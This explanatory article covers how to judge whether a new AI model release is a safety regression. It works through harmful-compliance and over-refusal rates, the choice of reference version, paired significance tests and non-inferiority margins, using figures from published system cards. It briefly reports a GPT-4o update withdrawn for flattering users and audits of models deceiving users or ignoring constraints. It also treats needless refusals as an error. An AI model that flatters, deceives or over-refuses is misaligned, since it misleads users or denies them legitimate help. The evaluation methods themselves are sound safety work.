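# Deciding when a behavior change between AI model releases counts as a safety regression

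## What changes between releases, and what a regression is

A safety regression is a change for the worse in an AI model's safety-relevant behavior from an earlier release to a later one, measured against a stated reference. The term is used mostly for large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers replace these models often. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart. A new model will answer some requests that the old one refused, refuse some that it answered, and differ in tone and judgment. Most of these differences matter to almost nobody, but a few are important. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered its users.

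### What a release consists of

A release consists of a model and the components around it. The model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. The developer usually begins each conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check requests and answers for forbidden subjects and block or reroute what they catch. A router may also choose which of several models answers each request, as in GPT-5.1 Auto, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The protections around the weights are called system-level safeguards.

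Any of these parts can change what users get while the weights stay the same. For example, Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the latest pair. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in those fields must apply to use Mythos.

A system prompt can make a model safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports a test in which the model received harmful requests through the API, the interface outside programmers use to build their own products, with no system prompt. It avoided helping with the harm 94.67% of the time. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, with that site's prompt in place, the figure was 99.53%. For the pair before that, Anthropic found some regressions in conversations about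 suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by updating the claude.ai prompt.

Routing can make a model seem worse when the model itself has not changed. In July 2026, users of Fable 5 were sure it had become dumber. The developer and blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

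### Versions and names

A version, or snapshot, is one fixed state of a model. It usually has its own identifier, often including a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Snapshots let a customer "lock in a specific version", in the words of OpenAI's *Chat Latest* documentation, whereas a product name can move from one snapshot to another. The name chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have, and OpenAI moved it to a new snapshot on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. The names that ordinary users see can also move. OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28 and kept the name, so anyone who tried it before that date and again some weeks later tried two different models.

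Behavior can change even under a dated or pinned model identifier. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but notes that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word from the model's candidates) can change, which occasionally shifts behavior slightly. Larger shifts can also occur under the same name. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without renaming either model, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

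### Where the word comes from

"Regression" is a programming term. In ordinary software, it means that something that used to work has stopped working after a change, often one that fixed something else. To catch regressions, programmers keep a set of tests, each pairing an input with the result the program should give, and rerun them whenever they change the code. If even one test that used to pass now fails, that counts as a regression.

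The method requires a specification of what the program should do, and a program that gives the same output for the same input. Language models meet neither condition. No complete specification exists for them, because developers write usage policies in general terms and users can type anything. A language model also normally picks its words with some deliberate randomness, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday with no update in between. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) draws a contrast with web development, where automated tools check that a page looks the same to the visitor before and after a change, and leaves open whether such testing is appropriate for language models.

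*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) compared five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, treating each of the ten pairs as a possible update. Each model classified online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four different wordings of the instruction. A flip is a change in the verdict on a single case between versions. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions flipped from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% had at least one such flip. By the programmer's rule, most of these upgrades would count as regressions.

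Looking only at the average score also fails, as Ma and colleagues show. In one of their two datasets, discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. That concentration matters for safety, and an overall score would hide it. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but raised it by 5.1 points with a prompt that included examples. Ma and colleagues propose testing slices, which are groups of related cases, and calling a regression only when a slice's score moves past a threshold. *CASPER* (2026) offers an automated way to do this.

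That task had an answer key, but in safety testing people disagree about which answers are correct. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on questions about illegal drugs, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one scenario it declined to name a dose for injection, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, including ones that actively discouraged drug use, though a nurse at a needle exchange might well consider the same responses correct. The company describes its grading as deliberately conservative.

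### Two kinds of error, four possible results

Most safety comparisons start from two ways a model can go wrong. One is harmful compliance, such as showing a man how to hide a tracking app on his wife's phone. The other is over-refusal, as when a woman asks how to check her own phone for a hidden tracking app and the model declines because the subject is stalking.

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests where the model gives help its policy forbids. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign test requests it declines. Anthropic instead publishes a harmless response rate, which is 100% minus the harmful compliance rate, and Google calls over-refusals "unjustified refusals". Neither rate means much alone, since a model could get a harmful compliance rate of zero by refusing every request, or an over-refusal rate of zero by answering every request.

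Put the two rates for an old and a new version side by side and there are four possible results. If both rates fall, the new release is an improvement. If both rise, it is a safety regression, and nobody needs a theory to say so. If neither moves by an amount that matters, the change is neutral drift, however different the new model may feel to talk to; Anthropic reached roughly this verdict on Claude Opus 5, which performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on its safeguards tests. If one rate falls while the other rises, the result is contested. (Where only one rate moves, that one settles the matter.)

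Contested results are the hard ones to classify, and they are not rare. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Fable 5.1 refused malicious requests less reliably than Opus 5, the company's previous release, and over-refused less, in at least one of the two settings in which Anthropic tested them. The table converts Anthropic's harmless response rates into harmful compliance rates.

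| Setting | Harmful compliance, Opus 5 | Harmful compliance, Fable 5.1 | Over-refusal, Opus 5 | Over-refusal, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 3.66% | 5.33% | 0.09% | 0% |
| claude.ai, with system prompt | 1.46% | 0.47% | 0.47% | 0.34% |

Without a system prompt, the newer model gives more harmful answers than the older one but slightly fewer needless refusals, so whether it has regressed is open to dispute. When the system prompt is added to the same two models, the newer one has lower rates of both, though the difference in refusals is small and the margins of error just overlap. Whether the change counts as a regression therefore depends on whether "release" means the bare model that programmers build on or the finished product.

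It also depends on the answer key. Most of the gap in the API setting came from the questions about illegal drugs, so somebody who approves of advice on safer injection will think the real increase in harmful answers is smaller than the table shows. Even if everyone agreed on every grade, the two rates would still measure different things, because an unnecessary refusal hurts the person who asked, while a harmful answer often hurts somebody else, like the wife with the tracked phone. The test results can't determine how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Somebody has to make that value judgment and defend it, whereas in software a failing test is enough to settle the question.

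### System cards and the people who use them

Developers publish most of these figures in a system card (Google calls it a model card), a document released with the model that describes how they tested it and what they found. Cards vary widely in length, and Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers seven areas: catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, safeguards and harmlessness, agentic safety (how the model behaves when it acts through software tools), alignment, model welfare and capabilities. The two rates above come from the safeguards chapter, where the single-question tests span 16 policy areas in seven languages. The chapter also covers longer simulated conversations in which another model plays a user who gradually steers toward something harmful.

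The cards also use the word "regression" for behavior that neither rate measures. In an automated audit of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users and ignoring explicit constraints, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 but an improvement on Mythos 5.

The card for a smaller update may be a few pages. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 mostly compares it with earlier versions. In it, OpenAI acknowledges "light regressions" in GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports automated content-safety results only as differences from Gemini 3.5 Flash, with improvements in green and regressions in red. Violations of content policy fell by 1.35 percentage points in English-style text tests and 5.45 points across languages, unjustified refusals rose by 0.25 points, and the score for the tone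 of refusals dropped by 3.31.

Strictly, that is a contested result with a small downside. Google DeepMind presents it as a gain in safety, with refusals still low, and says the slight regression in tone does not affect the model's overall safety. That may be right, but the card gives no starting levels, so a reader cannot tell whether an increase of a quarter of a point barely changes the refusal rate or doubles it.

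Someone still has to judge what the numbers in a card mean. Mowshowitz (2026), who has reviewed many such cards, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's judgments on the gravest risks are "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers a lot of data, the scores go up, and it then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He still thinks most of the decisions are good.

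The staff who decide whether to launch a model are the first who need to know whether a behavior change is a safety regression. Google DeepMind sets thresholds on child safety that a model must meet before release, and Anthropic considers outside testers' findings when deciding whether to launch. Programmers who build on a model also need to know, because they often cannot keep using the old one. Of the five models that Ma and colleagues studied, OpenAI had already scheduled four for retirement. These programmers also do not automatically get the protections of the developer's own chat site, so Anthropic urges them to write safety instructions into their system prompts. Ordinary users have the least information. They notice that the chatbot feels different but may guess wrong about the cause, as the complaints about Fable 5 showed.

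Regulators and governments also have an interest. Anthropic's compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI includes its procedures for assessing risk and bringing in outside testers. Before such rules, governments relied largely on companies' promises. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card and still had not published one by April 9. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused Google of breaking public commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit.

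## Comparing two releases: the reference version and the statistical test

To decide whether a new release is less safe, an evaluator first has to pick the older model to compare it with. A product may have several earlier versions. GPT-5.5 Instant had three (the launch model, a May 2026 update and a June update) before OpenAI replaced it in August, and their safety scores differ enough that the choice among them can determine whether the replacement looks like a regression or an improvement. The evaluator then has to work out whether the gap in scores is bigger than chance would produce, and what to conclude if it isn't.

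### Which earlier version

OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant, released on November 12, 2025, with two versions of its predecessor, GPT-5 Instant, dated August 15 and October 3. The new model did better than the August version on every listed content test, but slightly worse than the October version on four of them: disallowed sexual content, violent content, mental health, and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot).

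The two results are consistent because the October version was much safer than the August one. OpenAI had worked on it with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for both versions. Each score is the share of answers in which a grading model found nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids, so it equals one minus the harmful compliance rate. On mental health, the August version scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926. On emotional reliance, they scored 0.507 and 0.976. A successor could have scored 65 percentage points lower than the October version on mental health and still matched the August version.

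So one can defensibly call GPT-5.1 Instant either safer or slightly less safe than GPT-5 Instant, depending on the reference version. The October version is the right reference for what changed for users on November 12, because they had been using it for the previous six weeks. The August version is useful for judging whether OpenAI's models have improved since the summer. If OpenAI had published only the August comparison, its numbers would have been correct, but nobody outside the company would have learned about the four losses.

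The August version's scores are also low partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models had not given ideal answers. Such tests favor the newer model because they include the old model's known failures but not the failures peculiar to the new model, which nobody has found yet. The jump from 0.273 to 0.926 is far too large to dismiss for this reason, but a gain of two or three points on such a test deserves some suspicion, and a loss deserves more attention than its size suggests.

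Choosing a reference is harder in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, which found that the model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5, the most recent release, but better than Mythos 5, the earlier model in the same product line. Neither is obviously the right reference, because customers may be moving from either model. A report that names only one leaves customers moving from the other misinformed.

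OpenAI usually goes by the place a model takes in the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying ChatGPT users, with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, because that was the model it replaced. A July version of GPT-5.6 Sol already existed and stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but the safety tables have no column for it. They do have columns for the older versions of GPT-5.5 Instant:

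| Content category | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |

Whether the August model, GPT-5.6 Sol, counts as an improvement depends on which version of GPT-5.5 Instant it is compared with. It scores higher than the launch version in all four rows, but lower than the June version in all four. On gore, it is 16 points better than the launch version and 6 points worse than the June version.

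### Why the old model has to take the test again

OpenAI warns against comparing a new model's score with the old score published in the previous model's system card, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. If OpenAI relaxes a policy between March and August, an answer that counted as unsafe in March can count as safe in August. A new grading model may judge the same answer more strictly than the last one did. And when most models pass a test, the developer tends to replace the easy prompts with harder ones, which lowers every model's score.

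OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3 Instant show the size of the problem. OpenAI tested the model for its launch in March 2026 and again in August as a comparison for GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.911 on self-harm in simulated long conversations, but in August the model scored 0.816. GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model for free users, also scored 0.911, so comparing the two models' launch scores would show no change. Under the same conditions in August, Luna scored 0.095 higher than GPT-5.3 Instant.

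The error can also run the other way. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.868 on hateful content in March and a perfect 1.000 in August. Luna's 0.965 looks like a gain of almost ten points next to the March figure and is a loss of 3.5 points next to the August one. (The March category had a narrower label, "abusive conduct protected class", so OpenAI may have swapped the whole set of prompts.)

Retesting an older model does not always change its scores much. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026, the older model's scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content were within 0.3 points of its August scores. But an evaluator can't know that without running the test. Some published scores are also wrong. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anyone who had copied the old scores would have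 carried the error into the next comparison.

Both models therefore need to be tested with the same prompts, grader, policy and settings, preferably in the same week. Settings matter because a model may answer differently with more time to reason, and OpenAI tests its GPT-5.6 models at the lowest reasoning level available to users and without system-level safeguards. Matching these conditions doesn't rule out changes to the older model. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of older models, so part of the change in GPT-5.3 Instant's scores could come from changes to the model itself. OpenAI said its original scores were for the version shipped on February 26, 2026, but its August table gives no version date for that model. Separating the effects of changes to the model from those of changes to the test would require a stored copy of the exact version originally tested.

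### Small losses that add up

Comparing each release only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline, however careful the testing. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 96% of a fixed set of harmful prompts. Each of its next five successors scores one percentage point lower than the last, and the developer calls each one comparable to its predecessor. The fifth successor scores 91%, so the share of unsafe answers has more than doubled, from 4% to 9%.

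With 1,000 prompts per test, each one-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance, but the full five-point drop is detectable. Comparing the first and last models directly gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the data) of about 2.8 to 7.2 points lost. The developer followed its own rule at every launch, but the product still became less safe because the reference version was also less safe each time.

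OpenAI's scores on sexual content involving minors fell in two steps. GPT-5.5 Instant went from 0.991 in May to 0.939 in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.922 in August. OpenAI rated the August score comparable to June's, and the difference between them is small. Since May, though, the share of unsafe answers on these prompts has risen from about 1% to about 8%. The evidence for a sustained decline is weaker than these figures suggest, because the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.829 and May may have been an unusually good month. The prompts are also deliberately difficult, and the scores leave out the additional protections in ChatGPT. Still, a reader who compared August only with June would have no reason to check for a longer decline.

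OpenAI published a card for its October versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7, 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another addendum for GPT-6 Luna dated October 29, about three weeks later. At that pace, five releases that each lose one point could add up to a five-point loss in under four months. Testing each release against a fixed older version, as well as against the previous release, would catch the cumulative loss.

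### A one-point drop, worked through

Suppose the evaluator has chosen a reference version, and both models have answered the same 1,000 harmful prompts. The old model gave 960 safe answers and the new one gave 950. The new model may be less safe, or the difference may be due to chance.

The two totals leave out something the evaluator knows, which is how each prompt fared under each model:

| | New model safe | New model unsafe | Total |
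|---|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 930 | 30 | 960 |
| Old model unsafe | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Fifty prompts flipped. Thirty went from safe to unsafe and twenty from unsafe to safe, for a net loss of ten.

The simplest calculation ignores the flips and treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 prompts. The random error in a percentage depends on the percentage itself, p, and the number of prompts, n, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. For two separate samples the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

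√(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0093, or 0.93 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, which here gives −1.0 ± 1.8 points, or roughly −2.8 to +0.8. The interval includes zero, so by the usual convention the drop is not statistically significant.

Because both models answered the same prompts, their results can be compared with a paired calculation. Each prompt scores −1 if it flipped to unsafe, +1 if it flipped to safe and 0 if it did not flip. The average score is −10/1,000, which is the same one-point drop. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score, or 50/1,000 − 0.01² = 0.0499, and the standard error is √(0.0499/1,000) ≈ 0.0071. The interval is now −1.0 ± 1.4, or about −2.4 to +0.4. It is narrower because some prompts are hard for any model and others easy, and pairing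 removes that variation from the comparison. The only extra requirement is to keep the individual results.

McNemar's test addresses the same question using only the flips. If the two versions were equally safe, a prompt that flipped would be as likely to go one way as the other. Here, 50 prompts flipped, 30 one way and 20 the other. The test statistic, chi-squared, is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which here is (30 − 20)²/(30 + 20) = 2. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, which means that two equally safe models would produce a split at least this lopsided about 16% of the time. Significance at the 5% level requires a statistic above 3.84, which with 50 flips means a split of at least 32 to 18.

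Suppose instead that only ten prompts had flipped, all of them from safe to unsafe. The scores would still be 96% and 95%, but chi-squared would be 10 and the p-value under 0.002, because ten flips would rarely all go the same way if both directions were equally likely. The same totals can therefore reflect either a difference that could easily be chance or a clear regression, and a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell which.

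Some flips would happen without an update, because a model's answers are partly random. An evaluator can measure this by running the old model twice on the same prompts. If the two runs differ on 45 prompts, the 50 flips between versions are mostly noise. If they differ on only five, the new model has changed its behavior on dozens of prompts, even though its average barely moved. Drawing several answers per prompt from each model and comparing the averages reduces the noise, but the sample size is still the number of prompts, so a thousand answers to ten prompts are a sample of ten.

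### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

In the example, the evaluator could truthfully write that there was no statistically significant difference between the models. This would not show that the new model is as safe as the old one, though many readers would take it that way. The paired interval goes down to −2.4 points, so the data are consistent with a slight gain in safety but also with a rise in unsafe answers from 4% to 6.4%, a relative increase of 60%.

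A small test is much more likely to miss a real regression. If each model gets only 100 prompts and safe answers fall from 96 to 90, unsafe answers have more than doubled, from 4 to 10. Yet the unpaired interval for the change runs from −13 to +1 percentage points, so the drop is not statistically significant. If "comparable" means "no significant difference", a developer can more easily call a release comparable by testing it less. That is a bad incentive even if neither OpenAI nor any other developer exploits it on purpose.

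Drug trials address this problem by reversing the burden of proof. Before the test, the researchers fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss at which they would still accept the new treatment as no worse than the old. The treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. If a developer sets a margin of two points, the release in the example fails because its interval extends below −2. It would also fail a more lenient one-sided 95% test, where the limit is about −2.2. In the 100-prompt test, the interval extends far past the margin, so this rule gives a developer who wants to pass a reason to test more.

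Failing means the evaluator doesn't yet have enough data to rule out a two-point drop, not that the new model is two points worse. Suppose the developer runs 2,000 prompts and gets the same percentages, with 60 flips to unsafe and 40 to safe. The paired interval is now −1.98 to −0.02. The release barely passes the two-point margin, and the drop is also statistically significant, with a chi-squared of 4. The model is almost certainly a little less safe, but the loss is small enough to accept by the developer's own standard. Whether that counts as neutral drift or a small safety regression depends on the standard, so the developer has to state it before seeing the result.

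The margin is a judgment that can't be derived from statistics. If 4% of the old release's answers are unsafe, a margin of two percentage points allows the new release to give half again as many. Many people would accept that increase for crude descriptions of gore in exchange for a better model, but almost nobody would accept it for instructions on making a pathogen more contagious. A single margin for every category is therefore hard to defend, and so is a margin that somebody picks after looking at the scores.

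### Rare harms, many categories and steady averages

The calculations so far assume that unsafe answers are common enough to count, but some of the worst are not. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of prompts. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and an update doubles that rate. An evaluator would need around 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

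Developers get around this in part by testing on prompts that they expect to cause trouble. OpenAI describes many of its test conversations as close to a worst case, very long and seeded with bad behavior from earlier models. Failures then turn up often enough to compare, but the scores no longer measure how often users encounter them. Developers can instead measure real use with A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. For GPT-5.1, the A/B tests were small and undesired answers were extremely rare, so OpenAI warned of wide error bars. The two methods disagreed on mental health for GPT-5.1 Instant.

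Testing many categories at once raises the risk of a false alarm. With eight independent categories and a 5% threshold for each, two equally safe models have about a one-in-three chance of showing a significant difference somewhere. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With eight categories, 50 flips would have to split 35 to 15, instead of 32 to 18, to be significant. This reduces false alarms but makes real losses easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in safety testing. When one category looks suspicious, it is better to retest it on fresh prompts, where a real loss is more likely to reappear than a fluke.

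An average can also hide flips, as it did in the toxicity tests by Ma and colleagues. If 100 prompts flip to unsafe and another 100 flip to safe, the score stays the same, even if all the new failures concern, for example, teenagers with eating disorders. GPT-5.3 Instant is a real example. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI grades against written criteria, the model scored 95.3% on the consensus criteria, only half a point below GPT-5.2 Instant's 95.8%. Within that score, OpenAI found improvements in asking about missing information (+4.4%) and expressing uncertainty (+4.0%), but a 10.1% fall in emergency triage, especially in judging when to ask for context before referring someone to care. In the web version of the card, OpenAI describes the same 10.1% as poorer behavior in seeking context before referral and doesn't mention emergency triage.

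### How OpenAI labels its results

OpenAI publishes enough numbers for outsiders to check how it applies such ideas. The table below lists all the safety scores for GPT-5.3 Instant from March 2026. The first eight rows come from single answers to difficult prompts. The last three come from simulated conversations, where the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy.

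| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change from 5.2, in points | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 | −3.9 | Regression of low statistical significance |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 | +8.9 | On par or better |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 | −2.8 | Regression from 5.2 |
| Biology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | On par or better |
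| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 | −6.0 | Regression from 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.981 | +0.2 | On par or better |
| Hate | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 | +1.7 | On par or better |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 | −7.1 | Regression of low statistical significance |
| Mental health, conversations | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.985 | −1.5 | On par or better |
| Emotional reliance, conversations | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.992 | +4.0 | On par or better |
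| Self-harm, conversations | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.911 | −0.9 | Regression from 5.2 |

The largest fall from GPT-5.2 Instant, 7.1 points on graphic violence, is described in weaker terms than the falls of 2.8 points on self-harm and 0.9 points in the self-harm conversations, which are called regressions without qualification. Both descriptions could be right, because a small difference on a large test set can be better established than a large difference on a small one, but the test sets would have to differ a lot in size. In an unpaired test at the 5% level, a drop from 0.852 to 0.781 becomes significant at about 230 prompts, so the graphic violence test set must have had fewer. The self-harm drop becomes significant at about 810 prompts. Pairing would usually lower both figures. The 0.9-point fall would need more than 7,000 messages, and because messages from the same conversation are not independent,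 even that many would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent messages.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check this arithmetic, because the card doesn't report sample sizes. It also doesn't report confidence intervals, the name of the test, the significance threshold, the number of flips, or whether OpenAI corrected for testing eleven categories against two older models. OpenAI may require less evidence to call a loss on self-harm a regression because the subject is more serious. That would be a sensible policy, but the company doesn't say so. The safety tables also leave out over-refusal.

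Whether the hate score improved depends on which release is the reference. GPT-5.3 Instant is 1.7 points better than GPT-5.2 Instant and 9.1 points worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI names GPT-5.1 as a reference when it reports the loss on sexual content, where the fall from that model is 6.4 points, but it lists hate among the categories that are on par or better. There may be an innocent explanation, since a 9.1-point drop would not be significant with fewer than about 70 prompts. OpenAI also writes that the new model performs, on average, above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant on disallowed content. The plain average of the eight single-answer rows instead puts the new model last, at 0.905, compared with 0.909 for GPT-5.1 and 0.916 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's ranking holds if the three conversation tests are included, and some weighting by the number of prompts might also produce it.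 The single-answer average also hides losses since GPT-5.1, because nonviolent illicit behavior gained 26.5 points while the average of the other seven categories fell by about four.

By August 2026, OpenAI had defined performing "comparably" as having no statistically significant difference from the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. This is clearer than anything in the March card, but a small test can meet the standard even when the models differ in safety. The scores suggest that some of the tests were small. On extremism, the six models in the table had only three distinct scores, 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, as would happen if each answer were worth almost two points. The smallest test that could produce all three has 53 answers, of which 50, 49 or 48 were safe. If that is the real size, GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 0.943 to 0.906 amounts to two answers, and the unpaired confidence interval for the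 change runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 6. Calling the models "comparable" would then be accurate under OpenAI's definition, but it would provide almost no evidence that they are equally safe.

The same thing happened with an improvement in OpenAI's tests for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders, 17 points above the June model's 0.635, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences in this group of tests. It would presumably have described a 17-point loss the same way.

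The differences OpenAI reports also need careful reading, because an "exception" can be a regression or an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol was comparable in every standard content category "with the exception of gore and disallowed sexual content", and GPT-5.6 Luna was comparable in every category except gore. Sol's gore score had fallen by 6.2 points, while Luna's had risen by 3.8. Luna's change was apparently statistically significant, though a 7.1-point change on graphic violence in March had not been. Presumably OpenAI had enlarged the test, started pairing the results or changed its threshold. In the image tests, Luna had "a minor regression" on extremism with low statistical significance, which would count as comparable under the August definition.

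In the simulated conversations, OpenAI explicitly reported a statistically significant regression for Sol on self-harm, from the June model's 0.967 to 0.901. It did not comment on Luna, which also scored well below the June model, at 0.911.

Two months later the regressions were harder to attribute to chance. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card of October 7, these tests moved from the heading "Disallowed Content" to "Safe Completions". The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 went through the results in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), whose title means that GPT-6 is now free, refuses less and talks more. Compared with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna had significant regressions on self-harm (0.932 to 0.901), gore (0.867 to 0.812) and sexual content (0.971 to 0.899). In the tests for users under 18 it had four more, on age-restricted material, sexual content, emotional reliance and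 gore, with emotional reliance falling from 0.927 to 0.734. The August card had fourteen such categories in all. If the October card had about as many, chance alone would produce less than one significant regression on average, and GPT-6 Luna had seven. OpenAI argued that the answers behind the drop were mostly of low severity and came from a greater willingness to answer informational questions on sensitive subjects.

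## Weighing harmful answers against unnecessary refusals

OpenAI said GPT-6 Luna scored lower because it had become more willing to answer. A harmful compliance rate can rise for that reason, or because the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones. The difference matters because a more willing model at least refuses fewer people who had a good reason to ask, while a model with worse judgment may give more harmful answers without helping anyone else. An evaluator who also has the over-refusal rate can often tell which cause is responsible by using signal detection theory, a mathematical theory from the 1950s for distinguishing signals from noise.

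### Permissiveness and discrimination

The theory gives every request a perceived risk, meaning how dangerous it looks to the model. The model refuses when perceived risk exceeds a threshold, c. Harmful requests usually look more dangerous than benign ones, but the two groups overlap, because a question about finding a tracking app on a phone looks a lot like a question about hiding one. In the simplest version, perceived risk follows a bell curve in each group and the two curves have the same width. Put the center of the benign curve at zero and measure distance in standard deviations. The center of the harmful curve is then at d, which is the model's discrimination, or how well it separates the groups. (Textbooks write it d′.)

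An evaluator can work out c and d from the over-refusal rate, r, and the harmful compliance rate, h. The inverse normal distribution function, z, turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A share r of benign requests lies above the threshold, so c = z(1 − r). A share h of harmful requests lies below it, so c − d = z(h). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

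d = z(1 − r) − z(h).

Making a model more permissive raises c and leaves d alone, so r falls and h rises. Making it better at judging requests raises d. Suppose a developer has an old model and two candidates to replace it:

| | Over-refusal, r | Harmful compliance, h | Threshold, c | Discrimination, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 2% | 1.28 | 3.34 |
| Candidate A | 2% | 6% | 2.05 | 3.61 |
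| Candidate B | 2% | 12% | 2.05 | 3.23 |

Both candidates are more permissive than the old model. If the developer had just raised the old model's threshold until it refused only 2% of benign requests, its harmful compliance rate would have risen to 10%. Candidate A does better than that, so it is better than the old model at telling harmful requests from benign ones, even though its harmful compliance rate has tripled. Candidate B does worse, so it is less able than the old model to tell them apart.

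Candidate A's better discrimination doesn't settle whether the developer should release it. With a lower threshold for refusing, the same model could have refused 6% of benign requests and given harmful answers to 2% of harmful ones, matching the old model on harm and beating it on refusals. The developer instead chose a threshold that cut refusals further but produced more harmful answers than the old model, and better discrimination doesn't justify that choice.

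The estimate of d also has a margin of error. If each model answered 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and we treat the samples as independent, the 95% interval for A's gain in discrimination would run from about −0.03 to +0.57. A test that easily detects a tripling of harmful answers may therefore be too small to show that discrimination improved. The formula also fails when a rate is zero, as with Claude Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate in the API, because z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to each count, but the estimate then depends heavily on the number of prompts.

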